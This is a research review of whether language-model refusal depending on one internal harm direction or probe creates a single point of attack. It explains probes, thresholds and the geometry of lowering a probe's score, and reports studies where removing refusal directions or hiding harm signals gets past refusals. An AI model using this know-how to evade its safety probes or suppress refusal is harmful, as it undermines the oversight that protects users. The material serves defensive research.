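# Does tying refusal to one internal harm signal give attackers a single target?

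## How a refusal can depend on an internal harm signal

Developers train the language models behind chatbots to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. To produce a reply, a model computes many numbers, and researchers have found quantities among them that are high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. Any such internal quantity is a harm signal. In some systems refusal depends on a harm signal, either because training happened to produce the dependence or because engineers built it in deliberately.

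### Activations, layers and token positions

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's vector, so the vector accumulates information along the way. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that one model, Gaperon, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers.

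The choice of token matters because only the last token's activation can reflect the whole input. When a layer updates a token's activation, it can use earlier tokens but not later ones. The activation at "kill" is therefore identical in "how do I kill a frozen program" and "how do I kill my neighbour", even though "how do I kill" means something different in each.

Chat software also wraps each request in a template of a few fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, look for a harm signal in the two natural places this creates. One is the last token of the user's instruction, the earliest point at which an activation can represent the full request. The other is the last template token, immediately before the reply, where the activation can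 already carry information about the reply, including whether it will be a refusal.

### Directions

A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations along which some property varies. The usual way to compute one is the difference of means. A researcher collects a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $B$ of harmless ones, runs the model on all of them, records the activation $h(x)$ for each prompt $x$ at one chosen layer and token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

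$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

The direction is the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one. Computing it takes little data. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the same formula.

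Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of 4,096. Three harmful prompts give (4, 5), (5, 7) and (6, 6), with mean (5, 6). Three harmless prompts give (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), with mean (2, 2). The difference of means is $r$ = (3, 4). Dividing $r$ by its length, 5, gives a vector of length one, $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8). To find how far an activation lies along this direction, we multiply its entries by the matching entries of $\hat r$ and add the products. A new prompt with activation (5, 5) gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.0. The harmful prompts get between 6.4 and 8.6 and the harmless ones between 2.0 and 4.2, so the new prompt falls among the harmful ones.

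Researchers with access to the activations can also change them while the model runs. Subtracting 7.0 × (0.6, 0.8) from (5, 5) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along the direction. Adding $r$ to the harmless mean (2, 2) moves it to (5, 6), the harmful mean. Arditi and colleagues used these two operations to identify a refusal direction, one whose removal makes a model stop refusing and whose addition makes it refuse.

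Decoding harmfulness from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it to decide whether to refuse, because a model might compute a quantity that tracks harm perfectly and never use it when producing a reply. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) draws this distinction for the whole field. A classifier trained on activations shows what information can be decoded from them, but only an intervention on the activations can show how that information affects the model's behaviour. A harm signal therefore may or may not influence refusal, while a refusal direction does by definition.

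A difference of means can yield either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction, depending on which token's activations are used. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes its harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and its refusal direction from the template, using the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts for both. A difference of means also picks up everything else that separates the two sets. If the harmful prompts contain more alarming words, part of the direction will track vocabulary, and Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work that argues this about directions from the instruction token.

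### Probes, thresholds and errors

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and outputs a score. The simplest is the linear probe. It has one weight for each number in the activation, collected in a vector $w$, and one further constant $b$:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w \cdot h$ is the same multiply-and-add operation as before, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training uses activations from prompts that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The weight vector $w$ is itself a direction. *NeuroBreak* (2025) used 3,600 examples to train a probe at every layer of a model, and describes the weights as pointing toward increasing predicted harmfulness. The probes' accuracy rose from 76% in the early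 layers to 93% in the later ones.

With weights (0.6, 0.8) and $b$ = −5.3, the prompt at (5, 5) from the example above gets 7.0 − 5.3 = 1.7, which $\sigma$ turns into a score of 0.85. The harmless prompt at (3, 3) gets 0.25 and the harmful prompt at (4, 5) gets 0.75. To classify a prompt, the probe compares its score with a chosen threshold. At 0.5, it classifies all three prompts correctly. At 0.8 it misses the harmful prompt at (4, 5), and at 0.2 it flags the harmless one at (3, 3).

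In realistic data the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap, so no threshold can both catch every attack and avoid false refusals (refusals of harmless requests). Lowering the threshold lets fewer attacks through but causes more false refusals. To compare probes fairly, researchers hold one error rate fixed and measure the other. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary, harmless prompts. The share of harmful prompts that score above this threshold is the detector's recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

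That figure depends on which harmful prompts are tested. At the same threshold, Karne's linear probe flagged 94% of 647 harmful requests when they were worded bluntly and 43% when the same requests were worded indirectly.

Because most traffic is harmless, even a 1% false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real catches. Suppose that a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and that its probe has 94% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The probe catches 940 harmful requests and flags 9,990 harmless ones. Companies therefore put heavy weight on avoiding false alarms. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that looks for cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini models. They chose its threshold with a formula that counts a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss.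 In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report a system that would have refused 0.05% of queries during a month-long trial on live traffic.

These rates can also shift after deployment. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent dataset, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

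Like a probe, a model's refusals have a recall and a false-positive rate, but the model has no adjustable threshold for trading one against the other. Mishra and colleagues therefore set each probe's threshold so that it flags exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refuses, then compare how many harmful prompts each catches. A probe that catches no more than the model may still add something if it catches different ones, but its recall alone is little evidence of what it adds.

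### Three arrangements

Refusal can come to depend on a harm signal in three ways, and an attacker faces a somewhat different problem in each.

In ordinary safety training, developers give a model many examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. Training adjusts the weights in whatever way produces the refusals, which may end up depending on a single internal quantity. Developers don't choose that quantity or the layer where it appears, and discovering the dependence takes experiments like those Arditi and colleagues ran.

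In coupling, developers deliberately train or modify a model so that its internal harm signal triggers refusal. Chua and colleagues, for example, train harmfulness and refusal directions to activate together on harmful requests. Developers use coupling because a model may answer a request even when its activations represent that request as harmful.

Engineers can add a probe, a classifier that reads the model's activations, without changing the model itself. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system blocks the request, whatever the model would have replied. Because the model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Real systems often don't block a request on the probe's score alone. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a high probe score sends the exchange to a second classifier, a separate language model, and a weighted sum of the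 two scores determines the outcome. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier.

After ordinary safety training or coupling, the model itself produces the refusal, so an input that keeps the harm signal low can directly change the refusal into an answer. With an added probe, the attacker needs an input that the model answers and that also scores below the probe's threshold. This second requirement adds much less difficulty if the probe mostly detects the model's own plan to refuse, because, as Mishra and colleagues point out, such a probe cannot catch a request that the model is fully set to answer.

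### What an attack test measures

Tests of these defences usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. This rate depends on how the answers are judged. Searching replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" is easy, but a reply can lack such phrases and still contain nothing harmful. Arditi and colleagues therefore used a phrase search to count refusals and a separate language model to judge whether the content was unsafe.

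An attack's success rate also depends on how much the attacker knows about the defence. A static attack is fixed before the attacker knows the defence, and an adaptive attack is fitted to it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* lists static tests on existing datasets as a separate kind of evidence from red-teaming, in which people or programs actively try to defeat the safeguards. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against malicious instructions hidden in the data that a model retrieves. On one model, the most successful static attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. The adaptive tests covered only 40 cases, which the researchers had selected as vulnerable, so the choice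 of cases may explain part of the difference. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports a similar pattern for attempts to obtain harmful answers, with a defence that nearly stops a fixed attack failing about one time in three once the attacker adapts.

White-box testers see the model's weights and activations, while black-box testers see only inputs and outputs. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and researchers study them to learn how a system holds up against a worst-case adversary. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that every user has. Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access to it. Customers of a hosted model, which runs on a company's own servers, have black-box access, but they can still adapt by sending a prompt, studying the reply and revising. The adaptive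 attackers in the tests by He and colleagues did this. Chua and colleagues also assume attackers who can only send prompts, so their results do not establish how well coupling would hold up against someone who can compute the harm signal and watch it change.

An embedding-space attack is a white-box test that alters the numerical vectors a model receives in place of words. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* that users of a hosted model can send only text, so they cannot carry out this attack.

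A known signal with a fixed threshold gives an adaptive attacker a definite target. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) concedes that a white-box attacker who optimises against its detector's single score and threshold can almost always find a harmful input that the detector classes as safe. The same worry applies to a model whose refusals all depend on one direction, because an attacker might only need to change that signal to prevent a refusal.

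## The argument that one signal means one target

The argument has three premises: refusal depends only on the harm signal, the model can produce the harmful answer while the signal is low, and some input lowers the signal while still making the same request. If all three hold, an attacker can target the signal and ignore everything else the model computes. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) make the claim more generally, writing that existing external defences each commit to "a single decision point that adaptive adversaries can target".

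Let $s(x)$ be the signal for an input $x$ and $t$ the threshold at which the model refuses. The attacker needs a single input $x'$ that carries the original request, has $s(x') < t$ and gets a useful answer. Some inputs might lower the signal, and some low-signal activations might support harmful answers, even if no single input achieves both. Testing these premises separately would then suggest that the defense is vulnerable even though the attack fails.

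### What would test each premise

If refusal depends on a second quantity as well as the harm signal, an attacker who lowers the signal still gets a refusal and has to find and lower the other quantity too. But the premise can also fail in the attacker's favour. If a high signal doesn't reliably produce a refusal, the attacker may get an answer without changing the signal.

Finding a direction that refusal passes through doesn't show what information the model used to decide. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, investigated this by copying part of the activation from one request to a closely matched one and measuring how much of the difference in refusal was transferred. The copied part came from a "moral subspace", three directions that separate moral from neutral text. In OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights, copying more of the subspace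 had an increasing effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction produced.

This fits the single-target argument so far, but about three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral subspace. Changing that one harm direction would therefore leave most of refusal's inputs unchanged. The test used 42 pairs of requests and one model. In a looser comparison, Llama's refusals seemed to draw on broad moral content, so the premise may be nearly true of some models and false of others.

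If refusal depended only on the signal, the attacks that lower it most should also succeed most often. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that successful attacks came with a lower harmfulness signal in most of the models it examined, but the kinds of attack that reduced it most did not have the highest success rates. Either something besides the signal affected refusal, or some of the attacks that lowered the signal also made the model's answer worse.

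The model may also need the harm signal to produce the harmful answer. If so, an attacker who removes the signal gets past refusal but receives something evasive or useless. Researchers with white-box access can test for this by disabling refusal some other way, then comparing the quality of the answers with the harm signal intact and with it removed.

The remaining premise is that some rewordings lower the signal without changing the request. Testing this requires an adaptive search for such inputs and a judge who checks that each answer serves the original purpose. One working input proves that such inputs exist, but a failed search shows only that this attacker didn't find any with this budget.

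A false premise defeats the argument, but it doesn't make the system safe, since the attacker may have some other way in.

### How far an activation has to move

The argument gets much of its force from geometry. Take a probe whose weight vector $w$ has length one, and let its score be $w \cdot h$, leaving out the constant and the squeezing function, which don't affect the distances. Suppose a harmful request scores 5 and the threshold is 2. The attacker must change the activation by some vector $\delta$ that lowers the score by 3. If $\theta$ is the angle between $\delta$ and the direction exactly opposite to $w$, the score falls by the length of $\delta$ times $\cos\theta$:

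$$\|\delta\|\cos\theta \ge 3$$

Because a cosine is never more than 1, $\delta$ must have a length of at least 3. The smallest sufficient change is $-3w$, which points directly against the probe. If the activation has length 60, that is 5% of its length. The change leaves every component at right angles to $w$ as it was. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, that means 4,095 independent directions are unchanged, so in principle nearly everything the activation encodes about the request can survive.

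More probes raise the cost, though slowly. Let there be $k$ of them, all at right angles to one another, and let each score have to fall by $m$. The change then needs a component of at least $m$ along each of the $k$ directions, and by Pythagoras

$$\|\delta\| \ge \sqrt{m^2 + m^2 + \dots + m^2} = m\sqrt{k}$$

With 16 probes, the smallest change rises from 3 to 12, or 20% of the activation's length. The defender would need 64 probes to double that to 24. An activation of length 60 can score 5 on at most 144 such probes, because $5\sqrt{144} = 60$, and even then the attacker needs a change of only 36.

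Real probes may not be orthogonal (at right angles), and if they point in similar directions, the gain nearly vanishes. Similarity of direction is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal. For two probes with cosine $c$, the smallest change is $m\sqrt{2/(1+c)}$. This is 4.24 for orthogonal probes. At a cosine of 0.8, which is quite possible for probes trained on similar examples, it is 3.16, hardly more than for one probe.

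The same formula gives a larger number when the requirements conflict. At a cosine of −0.5, lowering one score raises the other, and the smallest change is 6. Derya and Sunar argue that covering many dimensions does not by itself protect detectors in general, since attackers have bypassed detectors that score thousands of dimensions at once. They put more hope in a conflict between the attacker's aims, because the attacker has to suppress refusal while keeping the activations looking like those of a harmless prompt.

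### Why the margin is only a lower bound

A white-box attacker can add $-3w$ to the activation directly, while a black-box attacker can only change it by rewording the prompt. If the available rewordings move the activation at a cosine of only 0.1 to the direction the attacker wants, the change has to be 30 units long to lower the score by 3. That is half the length of the activation, and the part of the change perpendicular to $w$ disturbs other things the activation encodes, possibly including the request.

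Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding a fixed vector to a model's activation almost surely gives an activation that no prompt produces. "Almost surely" here means with probability one over the random weights from which training starts. A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length, so there are finitely many possible prompts, and they produce finitely many activations at a given layer. The result holds for vectors computed as a difference of means, like the refusal direction. Even if someone picks a vector that forces a match at one token, the match almost surely breaks at the next.

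This protects a model less than it might seem to. The theorem covers only exact matches, and an attacker doesn't need to match any particular activation. If refusal depends on a threshold along one direction, any activation below the threshold will do. Ordinary harmless prompts routinely produce such activations. The finite number of prompts has no bearing on whether a prompt carrying a harmful request can do so too.

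The same researchers compared white-box and black-box access on 572 harmful requests, counting refusals by searching for stock phrases. On six small open models, steering got past refusal at least 98% of the time, and a simple black-box attack did so between 77% and nearly 100% of the time. A seventh model had received extra training to withstand disturbances to its activations. Steering worked on it 91% of the time, but the black-box attack never did. White-box results may therefore predict the success of text attacks well for some models and very poorly for others.

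A small margin on an added probe also doesn't imply an equally small margin on whatever the model's own refusals depend on. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it out can be almost orthogonal, although they must be closely aligned if both have lengths near one. If they are almost orthogonal, subtracting $3w$ would lower the probe's score but barely move the activation along the vector that represents harm. The proof shows only what is geometrically possible and involves no measurements of harm signals.

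The attacker also needs a useful answer. Harmful instructions are hard to grade, so in *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as biology and mathematics. They then ran eight known attacks and graded the answers. The attacks got past the refusals, but accuracy in mathematics fell by as much as 92%.

Newer models lose far less of their performance when attacked. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 attacks on Anthropic's Claude models using five biology and science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7%. The strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. Across all the models, performance fell nearly twice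 as much on the benchmark that demanded the most reasoning as on the one that demanded the least. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, recommend that developers not rely on attacks making a model less capable.

Neither study measured harm signals. Weaker models lost performance partly because they struggled to understand the altered inputs, which is unrelated to hiding harm. The figures therefore measure the performance lost to attacks in general. Keeping a harm signal low could reduce performance further if the model needs that signal to write the answer.

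### Whether doing harm requires representing it

The best reply to the single-target argument is that a model needs the harm signal to produce a harmful answer. To write working instructions for breaking into a network, a model has to keep track of the network, its weakness and the goal of the attack. If the harm signal consists of that same information, an input that hides the signal also ruins the instructions.

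*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case in which a model has a single harmfulness direction and only activations along it can produce harmful behaviour. In that case, no harmful output could get past a linear probe for that direction. The paper also considers the alternative that many regions of activation space lead to the same behaviour, so a probe may cover some of them and miss the rest.

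The reply's plausibility depends on what the signal tracks. A probe trained to separate harmful from harmless prompts may detect their subject matter, which the model has to represent to write the answer. Or it may detect something more like a verdict that the request is objectionable, which the model could presumably do without. For example, a locksmith's manual and a burglar's guide can contain the same steps, and a model could presumably write them out without representing the burglary as wrong. The defender faces a tradeoff, because a signal that tracks subject matter is hard to hide but will also be high for the locksmith, so a system that relies on it will produce more false refusals.

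*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both sides. The researchers estimated how much each of a model's weights contributed to writing harmful answers, then set the highest-ranked weights to zero, leaving out those that mattered for ordinary tasks. Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even in models whose refusals the researchers had disabled, and the models mostly kept their general abilities. Weights identified from one kind of harm, such as malware, also mattered for unrelated kinds, such as hate speech.

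A small set of weights common to many kinds of harm favours the defender, because it suggests that harmful answers don't come from many independent mechanisms. Yet the altered models could still detect harmful requests and explain their dangers, and the weights behind detecting, explaining, refusing and generating were largely separate. Generating harmful text and recognising it therefore seem to be different abilities, which makes it less likely that one requires the other. This doesn't refute the reply that generation should fail once recognition is gone, because the experiment removed generation rather than recognition.

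In the same experiments, after the weights that supported harmful answers were removed, Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about personal finance rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. Those weights were apparently also involved in answering legitimate questions on neighbouring subjects.

The method's effect also varied with training. With refusal disabled, it reduced harmful answers from OLMo-3 by 38.5% after the model had learned from example replies, and by 94.1% after a later stage that trained it to prefer some replies over others, for the same permitted loss of accuracy. Whether a model needs a given internal quantity to do harm may depend on how its developers trained it. If so, a result from one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

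Some findings by Chua and colleagues favour the necessity reply. They measured the harm signal during the answer as well as at the end of the prompt. In two of the three kinds of attack they examined, the signal was strong while the model wrote the harmful answer, and in one of those two it had been low at the end of the prompt. In the third kind it was only moderate. So models usually represent harm as they produce it. But the attackers weren't trying to keep the signal low, and the signal could accompany harmful text without being needed to write it.

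There is also direct evidence that different activations can support the same behaviour. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu found that strengthening one black-box attack got it past refusals more often, even as its activations moved further from the steered activations that had the same effect. When Bailey and colleagues hid harm signals, they often still obtained the harmful answers. On a more complex task, writing database code, hiding the corresponding signal made the code less accurate. The signal's necessity may therefore be a matter of degree, with hiding it having little effect on answers to easy requests but making answers to hard ones worse. One coding task is weak evidence for this, but Zhu and colleagues found larger losses on reasoning benchmarks, which also supports it.

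### Failure to act and failure to recognise

The single-target argument concerns attacks that lower the harm signal, but many successful attacks don't lower it. A model may comply even though its harm signal is high, which is a failure to act on the signal. Or the signal may stay low, so the model treats the request as harmless, which is a failure to recognise the harm.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that a model can encode a request as harmful and still accept it, even without an attack. They collected plainly worded harmful requests that models had accepted. The activations for these requests resembled those for other harmful requests at the last token of the instruction, but resembled those for accepted harmless requests at the last template token.

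Those clusters alone don't establish that the earlier signal concerns harm, so the researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. When they pushed the activations along the harmfulness direction, the model's answer changed from no to yes. When they pushed along the refusal direction, the answer generally stayed no. Without the added question, either push could make the model refuse the request. Zhao and colleagues also found that some attacks reduce the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely unchanged, so the model fails to act on a harm signal that is still present.

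The same gap appears in other settings. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with software tools keep much of their information about harmfulness but turn it into refusal less robustly. Much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before the model is told to use it. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) finds that, in attacks spread over several conversation turns, harmfulness stays easier to read from the activations than refusal does.

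Harm detection and refusal can also diverge across languages. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model whose middle layers contain a weak harm signal shared across languages. The activation change that accompanies refusal is largest in the late layers, and its cosine with the harm direction never exceeds 0.10. A model with this structure can detect harm equally well in every language but refuse more reliably in some than in others.

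Coupling helps when the harm signal is high but the model fails to act on it. It helps much less when the signal is missing, because the training that Chua and colleagues used can amplify a harm signal only where the activation already has some component along the relevant direction. One of their three kinds of attack suppressed refusal but left the harm signal high, and another lowered the harm signal at the end of the prompt. After coupling, the activations for both moved among those of ordinary harmful requests. The third kind produced activations nearly orthogonal to both directions, and these stayed among the harmless ones. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that coupling has nothing to tie refusal to when an attack erases the harm signal, and they leave that case as an open problem.

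Coupling helped even against an attack that lowered the harm signal, probably because of timing. A model can miss the harm in a request when it reads the prompt and then recognise it while writing the answer. If it keeps writing after that, it is failing to act on harm it has recognised, and coupling at the response tokens can stop it. For this reason, Chua and colleagues couple the harm and refusal directions in both the prompt and the response.

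The two failures are harder to tell apart in practice than to define. A high reading on a harm probe during a successful attack indicates that the model recognised the harm but didn't act on it. A low reading could mean that the model didn't recognise the harm, or that the probe missed the model's representation of it. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions can differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent, so a single averaged harm direction could miss a whole category.

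Against an ordinary model, an attacker can already lower the harm signal, or leave it high and suppress refusal. Coupling refusal to the harm signal is meant to prevent the second attack, which by itself makes the attacker's job harder. Coupling would make attacks easier only if training also made the model ignore other cues that used to trigger refusal, because lowering the harm signal would then get answers that it didn't get before. The OLMo-3 result, in which most of what drove refusal lay outside the moral subspace, suggests that a model can have such cues.

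## Experiments that change or read a model's internal states

Researchers who have a model's weights can test directly whether its refusals depend on one signal. They add or remove a direction in the model's activations while it runs and count how many refusals change. They can also check, without changing the model, whether its activations still indicate that a request is harmful when the model fails to refuse.

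### One direction in thirteen models

The claim that refusal depends on a single direction dates from 2024, when Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. For each model, they computed a candidate direction as a difference of means at every layer and at every template token after the instruction. They compared the candidates on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts and chose the one that worked best both when removed and when added, with as little effect as possible on the model's other behaviour.

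The researchers removed the chosen direction from the models' activations at every layer and token, and tested the effect on 100 harmful requests. The unmodified models refused nearly all of these requests. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. The researchers also added the direction at one layer while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those too. For example, when asked how yoga benefits physical health, one of the Gemma models replied that yoga could be dangerous.

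Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. They searched for a direction that worked in both tests, so the result shows that each model had at least one such direction, but not that it had only one. An attacker with white-box access needs only one, so the finding was bad for the security of open models whether or not they had others.

### Different refusals, different directions

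The 2024 experiment treated all harmful requests as a single class. Models also refuse requests that are incomplete, that exceed their abilities or that treat them as human, and they sometimes refuse harmless requests by mistake. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) assembled 11 sets of prompts covering these cases and several types of harm. They computed a separate direction from each set, using 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 that didn't. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion weights each.

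The directions differed. In Gemma 2, pairs typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly orthogonal. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to directions for incomplete or impossible requests.

Adding any of the directions nevertheless had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues used 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unaltered model refused half of each. With any one of the 11 directions added, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the refusals. With a direction derived from requests that treat the model as human, Gemma refused by saying it was not a person, while with one derived from incomplete requests, it briefly expressed confusion. Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses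 nearly everything, but the researchers also tried weaker additions and found the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals across directions.

Removing directions gave a different result. The table covers some of the directions that Joad and colleagues removed and shows the share of refusals that became non-refusals on a common pool of harmful prompts.

| Source of the removed direction | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
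|---|---|---|---|
| General safety refusals | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Requests for help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Harmless requests refused by mistake | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| All 11 sets mixed | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Most directions computed from a single set removed few refusals, but one computed from a mixture of all the sets removed most refusals. In a separate comparison by category, removing a safety direction nearly ended refusals of safety-type requests, but the model still refused 30% to 50% of incomplete, impossible and similar requests. This is hard to reconcile with the table's low figures for the general safety direction, so the result for the mixed direction is clearer.

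A simplified calculation shows how directions can be interchangeable when added but not when removed. Suppose each category's direction $d_i$ combines a shared part $c$ with a part of its own, $u_i$:

$$d_i = \sqrt{0.5}\,c + \sqrt{0.5}\,u_i$$

Let all these vectors have length one, and let the $u_i$ be orthogonal to $c$ and to one another. The cosine between any two of the $d_i$ is then 0.5, which is in the middle of the typical range for Gemma. Adding 10 units of any $d_i$ moves the activation 7.1 units along $c$, so they all push the model toward refusal equally well. But removing one $d_i$ from an activation that points along $c$ only halves the component along $c$, and the remaining half may be enough for a refusal. The average of 11 such directions has a cosine of 0.96 with $c$, and removing that average leaves only a twelfth of the component along $c$.

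Joad and colleagues found evidence that different categories of refusal share some internal features. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A small set of features was active across the refusal categories, while many others were active in only one or a few. Adding the average of ten refusal features increased both wanted and unwanted refusals, while adding randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

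The 2026 revision therefore casts more doubt on the claim that refusal is a single direction than on the attack. An attack using a direction derived from one narrow set of refusals may fail, but a direction derived from a varied set still removes 70% to 87% of refusals.

### Removal depends on the model

A single direction also controls more of the refusal behavior in some model families than in others. Reblitz-Richardson ran the removal test on harmful requests that were not used to compute the direction. The refusal rate fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama 3.1.

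Removing the refusal direction from Llama also lowered its accuracy on 48 moral judgements from 75% to 60%, whereas removing random directions of the same size left it at about 75%. In OLMo and Qwen, removing the refusal direction changed accuracy no more than removing random directions did. Llama's refusal direction seems to overlap with information that the model uses for other judgements. That may make it harder to remove refusal without impairing those judgements, though the test didn't measure whether Llama's harmful answers became less useful.

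The same kind of removal worked much less well on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Removing a direction taken from the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of its refusals. Removing a direction averaged over the model's written reasoning stopped 88% of them, but only because the output became incoherent.

In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) suppressed refusal in three models, including GPT-OSS-20B, by subtracting one direction, with attack success rates of at least 65%. A failed attempt to remove refusal may therefore reflect the choice of direction or intervention, so it is weak evidence that a model's refusals are robust or lack a single point of control.

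The OLMo results call for similar caution, because the effect of removing the direction depends on the method. The removal that ended the model's refusals altered its weights. When Reblitz-Richardson instead removed the direction from the activations at a single layer, the model changed its decision on 50 of 100 harmful requests, and in 33 of those cases it switched from answering to refusing. Random directions of the same size changed no decisions, so the direction clearly affects refusal in OLMo.

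Many components can contribute to a single effective direction. In OLMo, many attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, contribute to the refusal decision. The strongest head accounts for 11.7% of the measured contribution, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80%. Distributing refusal across many components gives little protection if their outputs all add up along one direction, because an attacker can remove that direction without identifying the components.

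### Harm and refusal at different tokens

These experiments concern the signal for refusal, which may differ from the signal for harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* locates the two signals at different tokens. Zhao and colleagues had noticed that refusals depend heavily on the template tokens after the instruction, even though the model has already processed the whole request by then, so they compared the last token of the instruction with the last token of the template.

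As the previous section described, harmful requests that the model accepted clustered with other harmful requests at the instruction token and with accepted harmless ones at the template token. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused clustered with accepted harmless ones at the instruction token and with refused harmful ones at the template token. The researchers also checked neighbouring tokens, but both groups clustered by harmfulness in every model only at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

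Interventions support the view that models represent harm and refusal separately. When Zhao and colleagues asked a model whether a harmful request could cause harm, it answered yes. Pushing the activations against the harmfulness direction changed the answer to no. They also report that a model's harm signal hardly changed after further training made it accept harmful requests. Chua and colleagues likewise map harm and refusal as separable directions, then couple the two.

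Mishra and colleagues tested the separation on 15 open models by using the models' disagreements. Take two models, A and B, and only those prompts that one refuses and the other answers. Let $\pi_A$ be the chance that A's score is higher for a random prompt that A refuses than for a random prompt that A answers, and define $\pi_B$ in the same way for B. If the score reflects only the prompt, it ranks the prompts identically in both models. Since every prompt that A refuses is one that B answers, $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ must then add up to 1. The test statistic is the excess over 1:

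$$\Pi = \pi_A + \pi_B - 1$$

The measure of dependence is zero for a score that ignores the model's decision and positive for one that follows it. It is about 0.45 for a model's probability of starting its reply with a refusal. For Latent Guard, the harm detector that Zhao and colleagues built, it was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token. In the early layers, dependence at the template token was as low as at the instruction token, but it grew from about the middle of the model onward. The test would miss a plan to refuse that all the models shared, but it supports the claim that the two tokens carry different signals.

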